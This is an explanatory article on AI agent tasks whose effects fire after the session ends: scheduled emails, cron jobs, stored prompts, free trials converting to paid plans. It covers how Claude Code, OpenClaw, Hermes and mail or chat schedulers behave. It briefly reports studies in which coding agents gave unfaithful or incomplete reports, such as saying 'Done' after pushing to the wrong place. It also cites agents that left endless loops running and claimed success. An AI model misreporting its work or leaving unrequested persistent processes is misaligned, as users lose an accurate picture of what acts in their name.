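# Delayed and recurring effects of AI agent tasks

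## Effects that outlast an agent's session

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It can run commands, fill in web forms, send email and buy things, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Much of what an agent does takes effect at once, but some effects occur after it has stopped working. For example, an email may go out the following week, a program may run every night, or a free trial may turn into a paid plan. These delayed and recurring effects matter to anyone who gives work to an agent, because the agent normally reports on the job before they happen.

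Willison (2025) recorded a short definition from a workshop held by the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Something has to run that loop, and the usual name for it is the harness: the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model asks for and returns the results. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

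$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the actions take effect, and U the person or institution that delegated the work. Keeping the parts separate helps with delayed effects in particular. At the end of a job the model stops producing output, but the environment, with its mail servers, clocks and billing systems, carries on.

### The report and the moment it describes

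A session is one run of an agent, from the user's instruction to the final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* uses the word in nearly the same way, for a running instance of an agent that performs a specific task. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their main source on what changed. They define a report as the agent's complete account of its work "at a particular point in a conversation", which is a problem for delayed effects because they can occur after that point.

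For example, a small shop might ask an agent on 1 March to prepare its spring campaign. The agent schedules an email to 400 customers for 8 March at 9:00 and a public post for noon that day. It installs a nightly job that exports sales data. It stores a prompt that will start an agent every Monday to write a summary. It also starts a 14-day free trial of a design tool that costs $20 a month afterwards. Then it reports "campaign ready", and the session ends.

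The report is true, but it describes a moment when no customer has received anything, no export has run and nobody has paid for the design tool. Checking the report against reality would not necessarily help. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judging an agent by the "outcome", meaning the state of the environment at the end of the run. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the check is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. That catches a false claim, but the campaign agent would pass the same check because the email is in the queue and the post has the right date. The check could also look for all five timers, but only if the person writing it thought to include them.

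Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports by coding agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The problem with "Campaign ready" is instead that it leaves out an effect. Yang and colleagues' method would not detect this, because it tests only the claims that a report contains.

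In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much agents leave out of their final messages by matching the claims in those messages to logs of what the agents had done, across 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Part of the omission is due to brevity, since a report that named every action would be as long as the log.

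In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is less sensitive to length. They drew 4,799 factual questions from the records of 37 programming tasks and had a language model answer each question from different materials. The model scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. When the researchers asked the agents the same questions at pauses in the work, the agents scored 93.6%, so the information was available on request. Two human annotators examined a sample of the facts that readers of the reports had missed. The largest group, 55% by one annotator's labels and 59% by the other's, was facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail to be useful. For example, from a line such as "nightly export installed", the shop's owner would learn that a job exists but not where it runs or how to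 stop it.

Both studies concern coding, and neither looks separately at effects still to come, so their figures do not apply directly here. An agent asked to schedule an email has a clear reason to mention the schedule, but it seems more likely to leave out things it set up along the way, like the trial.

### Triggers, firings and schedulers

A pending effect is a change that the agent's actions have set up but has not yet happened. Its trigger is whatever makes it happen, such as a time, an event or a missed deadline. The effect fires, or takes place, when its trigger condition is met. The scheduler is the program or organisation that keeps the time and carries out the effect, such as an operating system, a mail provider, a merchant or a bank.

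Agents increasingly manage triggers themselves. *Synergy* (2026) presents a system in which an agent keeps an agenda of items that start at a set time or when an event occurs. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that work over weeks, includes a setup in which the agent can create, list, change and delete its own one-time and recurring triggers, and can add an optional note on what each one is for.

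Users cannot assume that a session's timers stop when the session ends, because systems differ. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, tasks that belong to a session stop firing when the user closes the terminal, while other kinds of scheduled task continue. In the voice assistant that *Richard* (2026) describes, background tasks keep running after the conversation ends.

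Rules about the agent's own conduct don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant takes no further action until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other parts. In the shop's case, the timer could run out on the evening of 1 March and the email would still go out a week later, because sending it requires nothing more from the agent. A stricter reading would bar the agent from setting up anything that runs after the timer expires. The text doesn't make clear which reading is right, but it does require the assistant to avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" and to document how to reverse what it has done.

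*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) proposes a blunter control. A user could require that an agent leave nothing of itself behind, and the system would then remove the agent's access and scheduled jobs as soon as the task was complete. This would suit many tasks but would work poorly for the campaign, because it would delete the nightly export and the Monday prompt, which are part of the work, and would probably leave the design tool's trial in place.

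### What happens if nobody does anything

The five items look alike on 1 March, but they differ in what happens later if the owner reads "campaign ready" and never thinks about them again.

The email and the post each go out only once. Neglecting them causes no additional harm, although a mistake in the email reaches 400 people before anyone can correct it.

The export and the Monday summary are recurring effects, which fire repeatedly until they reach a limit or someone stops them. Some schedulers set a limit themselves. In Claude Code, a recurring task that belongs to a session deletes itself after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Without such a rule, a forgotten task keeps running. The Monday summary is also a scheduled prompt, a stored instruction that starts an AI agent again at a set time. The nightly export repeats the same commands, whereas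 in the Monday run a model decides afresh what to do. That run can therefore do something the agent did not plan in the first session, and can leave new pending effects behind.

The trial's conversion to a paid plan is a default effect, meaning that it happens unless someone acts before a deadline. The scheduled email also goes out unless someone cancels it, but the shop asked for the email, and nobody asked for a paid plan. The agent signed up for a free tool, and under the merchant's terms the owner is billed monthly if nobody cancels before the trial ends. Default effects like this are especially awkward to report. The session log has an entry for scheduling the email, but its only entry related to the payment is for starting a free trial, so a report that listed every logged action could still leave out the $20 charge.

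If every scheduler keeps working and no limit intervenes, the owner's neglect adds up as follows.

| Item | Kind | First firing | Total by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | one-time | 8 March, 9:00 | one mailing to 400 people |
| Public post | one-time | 8 March, noon | one post |
| Sales export | recurring | first night | about 305 exports |
| Monday summary | recurring (scheduled prompt) | first Monday after 1 March | 43 or 44 agent sessions |
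| Design tool | default, then recurring | 15 March | ten payments, $200 |

The last row has two kinds in it because the first payment starts a plan that renews every month.

An agent can also start a process that keeps running, such as a script that checks a folder for new files in an endless loop, which fits none of the three kinds. Strictly, this is not a pending effect, because it is not waiting for a trigger, but here too the agent's report describes only the start and the consequences accumulate afterwards. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents that had received routine requests left endless loops running on their owner's server, reported success and moved on. Unlike a recurring job, which is idle between runs, such a process uses memory and computing time until someone kills it, it crashes or the machine restarts.

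### Five questions for each item

The kind of effect settles what neglect will lead to. It does not tell the owner what to do about a particular item on a particular day, and for that five more facts are necessary:

1. Who holds the timer?
2. What fires it?
3. Whose identity or money does it use?
4. What ends it?
5. Who would notice?

The answer to the first question determines where someone has to go to change or cancel the item, which may be a place the agent can no longer reach. The second is easy to answer for an email scheduled for a set date, but harder for anything that depends on an event or a deadline. Asking about identity and money matters because permissions can outlast the task that justified them. When Zhu and Cai compare agents by how long they persist, they ask whether credentials and obligations survive along with objectives and memory. In a recurring effect they usually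 do, since each time it fires, it acts in someone's name or spends someone's money based on a decision made weeks or months earlier.

The fourth question needs care because ending an effect is different from undoing it. In *Richard*, cancelling a background task does not reverse the changes it has already made in outside services. An owner who discovers a wrong price in the spring email on 7 March can still cancel the email. By 9 March it has been sent, and the remedy is a second email with an apology.

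*The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, works through an invented case of a job that nobody notices. A user asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams, the company has retired the connection, the access key no longer works and the channel that received the reminders is closed. The job still runs every week, but its errors go to a log that nobody reads, because nobody regards the job as theirs. The case is not evidence of how often this happens. It shows why the question of who would notice is separate from the other four, because someone could know exactly where a timer is and how to stop it, and still have no reason to look. A job that keeps succeeding after its purpose has gone is even harder to spot, since it leaves no errors.

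## Scheduled jobs and agents that start themselves again

One scheduler could hold both the shop's nightly export, stored as a command, and its Monday summary, stored as a prompt. Stored commands are older and simpler, and stored prompts have most of the same problems.

### A cron job from line to output

On Linux and similar systems, the usual tool for recurring jobs is cron, a program that runs in the background (a daemon) and starts commands at set times. It takes its instructions from text files known as crontabs, which hold one job per line. An agent could install the shop's export by adding this line:

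`30 2 * * * /home/shop/export.sh`

The five fields at the start give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk matches any value, and the rest of the line is the command. This line runs the export script at 2:30 every night.

Each user account can have its own crontab. Cron checks every minute for jobs that are due and picks up edited files without a restart, according to *cron(8)*, the manual page for one common version of the daemon (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013). Once the agent has added the line, cron will run the job on schedule even after the agent's session ends. The command runs under the account that owns the crontab, according to *crontab(5)*, the manual page for the file format (Vixie, 2012). If the agent worked in the owner's account, then each night the script can read, change or delete anything the owner can.

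The scheduled job runs under the agent's account, but without the rest of the agent's working environment. Cron sets a few variables itself, such as the shell and the home directory, and does not load the settings of the terminal in which the agent tested the command. A script that relied on a password from those settings could work on the afternoon of 1 March and fail at 2:30 the next morning. An unescaped percent sign in a crontab can also cause a failure, because it ends the command and cron passes whatever follows to the command as input. If the agent added `$(date +%F)` to put the date in the file name, the command would work in a terminal and break under cron.

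Cron emails a command's output to the crontab's owner, or to the address in the MAILTO setting. An empty MAILTO turns the mail off, and on a machine without a mail program the output goes to the system log. On a small rented server, quite possibly nobody reads the mail or the log.

If a cron line restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, cron runs the command when either one matches. Vixie's example is `30 4 1,15 * 5`, which runs at 4:30 on the 1st and 15th of each month and also on every Friday. The same rule applies in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example `0 9 15 * 1`, which runs at 9:00 on every 15th and every Monday, although it looks like "9:00 on the 15th, if it is a Monday". In 2026 the job runs 63 times instead of the intended once, on 15 June.

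A cron job with a minute field of `*/35` runs on the hour and at 35 minutes past, not every 35 minutes, because cron restarts the count each hour. Cron also has no field for the year. An agent that wanted a job to run once, at 9:00 on 8 March, might write `0 9 8 3 *`, and the job would run again every 8 March until someone removed the line.

### Timers other than cron

For one-time jobs, Linux has the `at` tool, which stores a command, runs it once and then deletes it. Unlike cron, `at` saves the working directory and most environment variables when the job is scheduled. This makes the job more likely to have the settings it needs, but any password in those variables stays in the stored job until it runs.

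Many Linux systems also have timers run by systemd, the program that starts and supervises background programs. A timer normally consists of two files, one with the schedule and one with the command. It can be set to run a job once after start-up if the computer was off at the scheduled time, and it does not start a second copy of the job while the first is still running. A user's own timers normally stop when that user logs out, unless the account has a setting that keeps them running.

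An agent in a hurry may use none of these and leave a loop in the background instead:

`while true; do ./export.sh; sleep 86400; done &`

This loop runs the export, waits a day and starts over. It does its own timing instead of using a scheduler, so it isn't listed in any crontab. Its start time also drifts because the wait begins when the export ends. If each export takes ten minutes, after a month the job will start five hours later in the day.

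Cloud schedulers run the timer on a provider's computers, which call a web address or start a program at the set time. The job then depends on the provider instead of the owner's machine. In August 2026 a developer described a cloud scheduling failure on Atlassian's forum, in *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation*. The trigger fired normally until 22:42 UTC on 8 August, stopped, and resumed on its own roughly 36 hours later. The rest of the app worked throughout, and there was no error or log entry. This is one developer's account, but any run that never starts leaves nothing in the log, so someone has to notice that an expected result is missing.

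### What goes wrong between setting and firing

Cron compares each job's schedule with the current minute. If the computer is off at 2:30, the export doesn't run that night, and cron doesn't run it later, though a companion program, anacron, can run daily, weekly and monthly jobs late. If the export copies the whole sales table, the next night's run will include anything that was missed, but an export that copies only the previous day's sales will leave a permanent gap.

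Clock changes are harder to reason about. In 2026, clocks in most of the United States jumped from 2:00 to 3:00 on 8 March, so there was no 2:30 that night. The two manual pages for cron contradict each other about what happens to jobs affected by a clock change. According to *crontab(5)*, a job in the missing hour does not run, and a job in the repeated hour in autumn runs twice. According to *cron(8)*, the daemon runs the skipped job immediately after the change and avoids running a job twice, at least for jobs with a specific time. Debian's documentation for its own version of cron matches *cron(8)*, so the passage in *crontab(5)* is probably a leftover. An agent could avoid the problem by scheduling the job for 4:30.

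Newer schedulers handle clock changes in different ways. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, its schedules skip a local time that does not exist and use the first occurrence of one that repeats. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) reports that the Claude Desktop app fell into an infinite loop when it looked for tasks in the hour skipped by the clock change. Anthropic disabled scheduled tasks in the desktop app while it investigated, which also stopped tasks set for other hours. It released a fix the same day.

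Time zones cause errors that are harder to notice. Cron uses the machine's local time unless the crontab specifies another zone. Its log always uses local time, so the schedule and the log can show different times for the same job. In OpenClaw, when no time zone is given, a one-time job uses UTC, while a cron expression uses the host machine's local time. If the shop were in New York and its agent scheduled a one-time job for "9:00 on 8 March", the job would run at 5:00 a.m. local time.

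Runs can also overlap. Ordinary cron starts a job at its scheduled time even if the previous run has not finished, and two exports that write to the same file could corrupt it. NetBSD's cron has an option that holds back new runs until the earlier one finishes.

A scheduled job can also fail because of something it depends on but doesn't contain, such as a password, file, account or recipient. Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting*, a guide to the scheduler in the company's open-source agent Hermes, warns that a script may have moved, an add-on may be missing from the machine, or a chat bot may lack permission to post. If Hermes cannot read its job file, the scheduler fails silently. If only the delivery of the result fails, the job still runs and its actions take effect, but the user doesn't hear about them.

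A job's destination can also change without delivery failing. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, Hermes looks up the recipient when the job fires, so a job addressed only to "slack" posts in whatever channel is the Slack default at that moment. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a job set to reply in the last-used channel can start posting in a group conversation if the user moves there. The shop's owner might approve a sales summary in a private chat in March and find it in a group chat with suppliers in June.

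If a machine crashes while a scheduler is sending a message, there may be no record of whether the message went out. Retrying after the restart could send a duplicate, but not retrying could leave the recipient without the message. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, a one-time job interrupted at this point stays disabled with its delivery marked "Unknown", and the user should check with the recipient before retrying. Hermes does not retry such deliveries either. This caution seems right for an email to 400 customers, since it is easier to send a missing email than to take back 400 duplicates. But it means that a scheduler's records may not show whether an effect has happened, even after the scheduled time has passed.

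### What a scheduled prompt leaves open

OpenClaw can store both "command" jobs, which run a fixed program without calling a model, and "agent message" jobs, which start a model with a stored prompt. Hermes offers the same choice. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a "no-agent mode" that runs a plain script and delivers its output unchanged.

Someone who reads the export script can predict fairly well what it will do tonight. The Monday prompt might be "Summarise last week's sales and deal with anything unusual". The timing and the instruction are set in advance, but the model's actions depend on what it finds when the job runs.

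The model may be different by then. An OpenClaw job with no model specified generally uses the agent's default, so if the owner switches the default to a newer model in June, the Monday summary switches too, although nobody has edited it. In the Claude Desktop app, the model can also depend on whether a task runs on time. According to Anthropic, a task can use the default model set by the user's organisation, but a late run that starts as the app opens may use the account's default instead.

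A job's instructions can also change between runs. The Desktop app keeps each task's prompt in a file on the user's computer, and an edit to that file takes effect at the next run. Hermes jobs can use "skills", which are reusable instructions in separate files. According to Nous Research's documentation, Hermes reloads them at each run, so editing a skill for some other purpose would change every scheduled job that uses it.

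Each Hermes job starts without the earlier conversation and cannot ask the user questions, though it loads the agent's long-term memory. If the shop's owner mentioned on 1 March that orders under $1 are tests, and the agent didn't put this in the job's prompt or its memory, the Monday summary will count them as sales.

This flexibility has advantages. If someone renames a column in the sales data, a script may crash, whereas a model will probably understand what happened and carry on. But the model might also decide that the change was a mistake and restore the old name. The prompt "deal with anything unusual" permits both, so the owner could not tell from reading it in March which to expect.

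OpenClaw tries to reduce the uncertainty with a trial run. When a user has asked for much the same job several times, the agent offers to schedule it. It restates the task and the time in plain words, for example "Every weekday at 07:00 Europe/Vienna", and asks for confirmation. It then creates the job, runs it once immediately and removes it if the run fails. OpenClaw promises that "what you approve is exactly what the schedule will produce". This is roughly true for a command but too strong for a prompt, because the trial shows only what one model did with one day's data.

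### Claude Code's three schedulers

Anthropic offers three kinds of scheduled task for Claude Code, and all of them store prompts. They differ in where the timer is and what has to be running.

Session tasks belong to a single conversation in the terminal. The scheduler checks every second for tasks that are due, but a task starts only when Claude is idle. If a task comes due several times while Claude is busy, it runs only once afterwards.

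The task may also start at a different time from the one in its schedule. If every user's tasks started on the hour, the requests would all reach Anthropic's servers together, so Claude Code spreads them out on purpose. Anthropic sets the limit for a recurring task at half the gap to the next run, and never more than 30 minutes:

$$d \le \min\left(\frac{P}{2},\ 30\ \text{minutes}\right)$$

In Claude Code, a recurring task set for 7 and 37 minutes past the hour can start up to 15 minutes late, which is half the gap between runs. With a delay of 14 minutes, it would run at 21 and 51 minutes past. A daily task set for 9:00 can start as late as 9:30, but the delay is the same every day. A report that gives the schedule as "daily at 9:00" could be off by half an hour, though Claude Code shows the actual time of the next run. Tasks that run every five minutes are not delayed. One-time tasks set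 for the hour or half hour can start up to 90 seconds early, and those set for any other minute start on time.

Closing the terminal stops session tasks from firing but does not cancel them. If the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores its recurring tasks unless they have expired, and its one-time tasks unless their time has passed. It does not make up runs missed while the session was closed. Suppose an agent sets a one-time task for 20 March and the user closes the terminal on 1 March. If the user resumes that session on 18 March to check something and leaves it running, the task will fire two days later.

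Claude Code does not restart commands that were running in the background when a session resumes. It also does not restore self-paced loops, in which Claude chooses to wait between one minute and one hour before the next round. A user can move a session to the background, where its loops keep running without a terminal. If the user then opens that session and leaves by pressing Ctrl+C twice, a loop that is waiting for its next round continues. Pressing Esc before leaving stops the loop.

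Desktop tasks run on the user's own computer, and only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Each run is a new session. When the app starts or the computer wakes, the app checks for runs it missed in the past seven days and runs only the most recent one. Anthropic points out that a task scheduled for 9:00 might therefore run at 23:00, and suggests writing a time limit into the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the review after 17:00. The app does not start a run while the previous one is still going, and it lists skipped runs in the task's history with the reason.

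Cloud tasks, previously called "routines", run on Anthropic's servers, so they continue when the user's computer is off. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes three kinds of trigger: a time, a message from another program, or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a proposed change to a project. One task can combine all three, and each matching event starts its own session. The schedule therefore may not show when a task will next run, because a message or GitHub event could start it sooner. Scheduled runs must be at least one hour apart.

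Desktop and cloud runs handle permissions differently. A desktop run that reaches a step needing approval stops until someone answers, which could take days if nobody opens the session. To avoid this, the user can run the task once and choose "always allow" at each request. A cloud run never stops for approval and works within limits the user set beforehand. By default, it can use every outside service the user has connected to Claude. Everything it does, including code changes and chat messages, appears under the user's name. The shop's staff would have no obvious way to tell a message the owner wrote from one the Monday task sent.

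### OpenClaw and Hermes

Both OpenClaw and Hermes have a background program called a gateway, which connects the agent to chat apps and tracks when scheduled jobs are due. In OpenClaw, scheduled jobs fire only while the gateway is running. Nous Research's two guides to Hermes contradict each other on whether an ordinary terminal chat can also fire jobs. It is safer to assume that it cannot, as the troubleshooting guide states.

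OpenClaw became known for its "heartbeat", which woke the agent at regular intervals to see whether anything needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the original form, in which the model received a prompt every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login, to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do. Heartbeat runs created no task record, and the chat history did not show runs that found nothing.

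OpenClaw has since replaced this arrangement. Scheduled checks are now ordinary jobs, each with its own schedule, prompt and run history. During setup, OpenClaw creates one such job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default (48 times a day) and can message the owner. Because no agent creates this job while working on a task, an agent would have no reason to list it in a session's final report. But the owner can now find it among the other jobs and delete it permanently.

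Some OpenClaw jobs watch for a condition. A small script runs at intervals of 30 seconds or more and starts the model only if something has changed, such as the result of a software test. Other jobs let the model choose when it runs next within limits, for example between 15 minutes and four hours. Nobody can list in advance when jobs like these will fire, although the limits are known.

According to the v2026.8.1 release notes, OpenClaw also prevents a job from gaining more access to connected tools than it had when someone created or reauthorised it, and checks that access against current policy at every run. Connecting the shop's bank account in July would not give the Monday summary access to it. Some older jobs need to be edited or reauthorised to keep their access.

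Hermes has an unusually explicit rule for late runs. It calculates a grace period g from the time between runs P:

$$g = \min\left(2\ \text{hours},\ \max\left(120\ \text{seconds},\ \frac{P}{2}\right)\right)$$

The grace period is 30 minutes for an hourly job and two hours for a daily or weekly job. If the gateway comes back within that time, Hermes runs the job late. After that, it merges all the runs it missed into one catch-up run. If the operator has turned catch-up off, it logs the skip with a reason instead. One-time jobs get only 120 seconds. If the machine restarts at 8:58 and the gateway is back at 9:05, a reminder for 9:00 never fires, though Hermes leaves a note explaining why, according to Nous Research's documentation.

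Resuming a paused recurring Hermes job can trigger a run that the user may not expect, because Hermes treats a run that came due during the pause as overdue. For example, if an owner pauses the Monday summary for a three-week holiday and resumes it on a Thursday, Hermes will by default produce a summary that Thursday.

The timer for a Hermes job can be on the machine that runs the job or on Nous Research's servers. Normally, the gateway checks a local file every 60 seconds. With an optional service called Chronos, the gateway schedules a callback from Nous Research's servers for when the next run is due, so it can shut down completely between runs. The job looks the same to the user either way.

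The differences between these schedulers are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a task should run every day at 9:00 on a laptop that is off from Sunday evening until 14:00 on Wednesday, and so is off for the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday runs. With default settings, and assuming the owner opens the necessary program on Wednesday, the results are as follows.

| Scheduler | What happens to the three runs |
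|---|---|
| cron | none of them takes place; the next run is on Thursday |
| Claude Code session task | none takes place; if it has not expired, the next run is on Thursday |
| Claude Code desktop task | one run on Wednesday afternoon |
| Claude Code cloud task | all three take place on time, since the laptop is not involved |
| Hermes | one catch-up run on Wednesday afternoon |
| OpenClaw | the gateway reschedules the overdue job instead of running it during start-up |

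### Scheduled tasks in hosted assistants

ChatGPT users can schedule tasks without running any software of their own. OpenAI limits how many tasks a user can have active at once, from three on the Free and Go plans to 15 on the Pro and Enterprise plans. Plus users can have five, and Business and Edu users can have ten. Free users can schedule a recurring task at most once a day and choose a period such as "morning" instead of an exact time. A task may stop responding because it is waiting for approval or because the user's connection to another app has lapsed. In June 2026 OpenAI added a page that shows each active task and its next run, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*. Microsoft's agent service for running Azure systems has a similar list, which marks each automation as On, Off, Ended or Failed and shows how many runs it has completed.

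Tarre also describes monitoring tasks in ChatGPT, which check for changes and notify the user only when there is something to report. This spares people messages saying that nothing has happened, but it makes silence ambiguous. If the shop asked for an alert whenever a supplier changed its prices and heard nothing for a month, the prices might be stable, or the task might have stopped in the first week. OpenClaw advises making such checks report failures and timeouts as well as successes. That helps when a check runs and fails, but not when it never starts, as with the Atlassian trigger. A count of completed runs would reveal the problem to someone who compared it with last week's.

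## Scheduled emails and timed posts

The shop's email to its customers is simpler than a scheduled job or prompt because the agent wrote the text on 1 March and the scheduler only has to send it on 8 March. But nobody rereads the text before then, so the email goes to 400 customers even if something in it is no longer true.

### From the agent's call to the inbox

Mail providers schedule messages in different ways. *The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019), an open standard for programs that read and send mail, separates a message from the instruction to send it. The agent first saves the email on the server, then creates a "submission" that points to the saved email and includes an envelope with the return address and the delivery addresses. If the agent supplies no envelope, the server makes one from the To, Cc and Bcc lines. The server checks that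 the message is valid and that the user may send it, then gives the submission an identifier and a `sendAt` time, when it will release the message.

The delay comes from an extension to SMTP, the older protocol with which mail programs hand messages to a server. White and Vaudreuil (2007), in *SMTP Submission Service Extension for Future Message Release*, define two hold instructions: HOLDFOR, followed by a number of seconds, and HOLDUNTIL, followed by a date and time in UTC. For a shop in New York, the line would be:

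`MAIL FROM:<shop@example.com> HOLDUNTIL=2026-03-08T13:00:00Z`

The server must then keep the message until 13:00 UTC, which is 9:00 in New York on that date. Not every server follows the standard. According to the bug report *SMTP FUTURERELEASE*, the mail server Stalwart expects the number of seconds since 1970 instead of a date, so an agent would have to write the same time as 1772974800.

At 9:00 the server passes the message to the recipients' mail servers. For each recipient, a JMAP field shows whether the message is queued, delivered, failed or "unknown". After another company's server accepts the email, the shop may never see a status other than "unknown".

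Anyone who looks for the email during the week may think it has already gone out, because JMAP lets a program move a message from Drafts to Sent as soon as the server accepts the submission. A delayed message can then appear in Sent on 1 March, a week before any customer receives it. The Date line can also mislead, because it does not change when the server releases the message. White and Vaudreuil allow the sending program to put the future date there in advance. If it doesn't, customers may receive an email on 8 March that is dated 1 March, and some mail programs may sort it below a week of newer messages.

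### Where the message waits

Once a provider's server holds the message, the shop's computers can be off. Alternatively, a program on the user's machine can keep the message and send it at the scheduled time. Microsoft's Outlook can work either way. According to *Delay or Schedule When an Email Sends*, a help page from the school district SAU 19, an email scheduled in the web version goes out whether or not the user is logged in, while one scheduled in the desktop program waits until the user is logged in again. Slipstick, a website about Outlook, recommends the web version to a reader who wanted to send emails during a holiday without starting a laptop every day.

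An agent that works by clicking through the owner's screen might use whichever version of the email program is open, and "scheduled for 8 March at 9:00" would describe both. 8 March 2026 is a Sunday, so if the owner closes the laptop on Friday evening and opens it on Monday, the desktop program sends the email on Monday, after a weekend sale has ended. This is worse than a cron job missing its time, because the job then does nothing, while the late email still reaches everyone.

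WordPress, the website software, keeps scheduled posts on a server but checks for due tasks only when somebody loads a page, according to WordPress' *Cron*. A task set for 2:00 p.m. may therefore run at 5:00 p.m. if nobody visits in between. The shop's public post could be hours late if it were on a quiet WordPress site. WordPress guarantees that every task will run eventually, but a user disputes this in a bug ticket on WordPress Trac, having found scheduled posts in the queue that the site never published.

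### What can still change during the week

The JMAP envelope, which holds the recipients' addresses, is fixed when the agent creates the submission. A customer who unsubscribes between then and the send time still gets the email, and one who joins in that period does not. If the agent instead wrote to a single mailing-list address, such as customers@example.com, the list's server replaces that address with the current members when the message arrives, so "400 customers" in the agent's report is only an estimate.

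An attached price list is part of the message, so it shows the prices of 1 March. A link opens the document as it is when a customer clicks, and many emails also load their images from the web when the recipient opens them. The owner could therefore correct a linked price list after the email has gone out, but not an attached one. However, if a colleague moves the document or restricts access to it on 6 March, 400 people will have a dead link.

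An agent cannot switch a JMAP submission to a different email, so it has to cancel the submission and create another to correct the text. Deleting either the saved email or the submission does not stop the sending, and deleting the submission also removes the record needed to cancel it.

In WordPress, deleting a scheduled post or turning it back into a draft prevents publication. The code in WordPress' *_future_post_hook( int $deprecated, WP_Post $post )* shows that the timer stores only the post's identifier. WordPress reads the text when it publishes the post, so later edits are included. An owner used to WordPress might delete a scheduled email, see it vanish from the folder and wrongly assume that it will not go out.

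The social network Mastodon stores a copy of the text and settings with the scheduled post. According to Mastodon's *scheduled statuses*, a program can change the publication time but not the text, so correcting the text again means cancelling the post and scheduling a new one. Some settings may not be fixed until the post is published. In Mastodon's examples, the visibility and language fields are empty, and Mastodon probably fills them from the account's settings at the time of posting. If so, an owner who switched the account's default to followers-only on 5 March would also restrict a scheduled post that the agent had meant for everyone.

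To change a scheduled email in Gmail, a user has to cancel it, which turns it into a draft, then edit it and schedule it again, according to Google's *Schedule emails to send*. An agent that stops before rescheduling the email leaves it unsent in drafts.

### Finding a scheduled message again

When a program schedules a message in Slack, the workplace chat service, Slack returns an identifier, the posting time and the stored text, according to Slack's *chat.scheduleMessage method*. The program can use the identifier to cancel the message. Some toolkits handle this step for the developer. Vercel's *Chat SDK now supports scheduled Slack messages* describes a `schedule()` call that returns an object with its own `cancel()` function. This is convenient while the program runs, but if the program ends without saving the identifier, the object is lost and the message stays in Slack's queue.

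Slack's list of pending messages may be incomplete. Slack's *chat.scheduledMessages.list method* says the list includes only messages that a program scheduled with the same access token, and leaves out any that a person scheduled in Slack itself. So if the campaign agent used one token and the owner's checking tool uses another, the tool will not find the agent's messages. Roam, another chat service, has a similar restriction on cancelling. Its *Cancel a scheduled message* says that only the bot identity that scheduled a message may cancel it, and that any other bot gets the same "not found" error as for a message that never existed.

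A program that lists WordPress posts can miss the scheduled ones. The request returns only published posts unless the program asks for another status, according to WordPress' *Posts*. To get scheduled posts, it has to ask for the status "future".

In JMAP, each submission has an `undoStatus` of pending, final or canceled. To find waiting emails, it is better to search for a `sendAt` time in the future than for a status of pending. A server that cannot cancel messages marks every submission final from the start, even one it will hold for another week, so an agent should never report "final" as "sent". A search for "pending" can also return emails that have already gone, because a server that can cancel messages may leave the status unchanged after sending. Searching by `sendAt` still misses an email whose submission record someone has deleted.

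The plain SMTP extension offers the least control over scheduled messages. A program can use it to have the server hold a message, but the extension adds no commands, so the program has no standard way to list or cancel held messages afterwards. The provider may offer a way to do this on its website.

| Interface | Identifier returned | Listing pending items | Last chance to cancel | How far ahead |
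|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP hold | none defined | no command | no command | the server announces its limit |
| JMAP | submission id | search by `sendAt` | before the first delivery, if the server supports cancelling | the server announces its limit |
| Slack | scheduled message id | same token only | more than 60 seconds before posting | 120 days |
| Mastodon | scheduled post id | up to 40 per request | until publication | no date limit in the documentation |
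| WordPress | post id | posts with status "future" | until publication | no date limit in the documentation |

A JMAP server that does not support delayed sending reports a maximum delay of zero seconds, so an agent should check this limit before promising to send an email later. Slack allows messages to be scheduled up to 120 days ahead, so a message scheduled on 1 March can post no later than 29 June. Slack also accepts at most 30 scheduled messages for the same channel within any five minutes, and warns of a bug that stops a scheduled message from posting if the program attached metadata to it. Mastodon limits the number of scheduled posts more than their dates. An older copy of its source code, libreCMC's *scheduled_status.rb*, allows 300 scheduled posts per account and 25 for any one day. Gmail allows 100 scheduled emails.

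### When cancelling stops working

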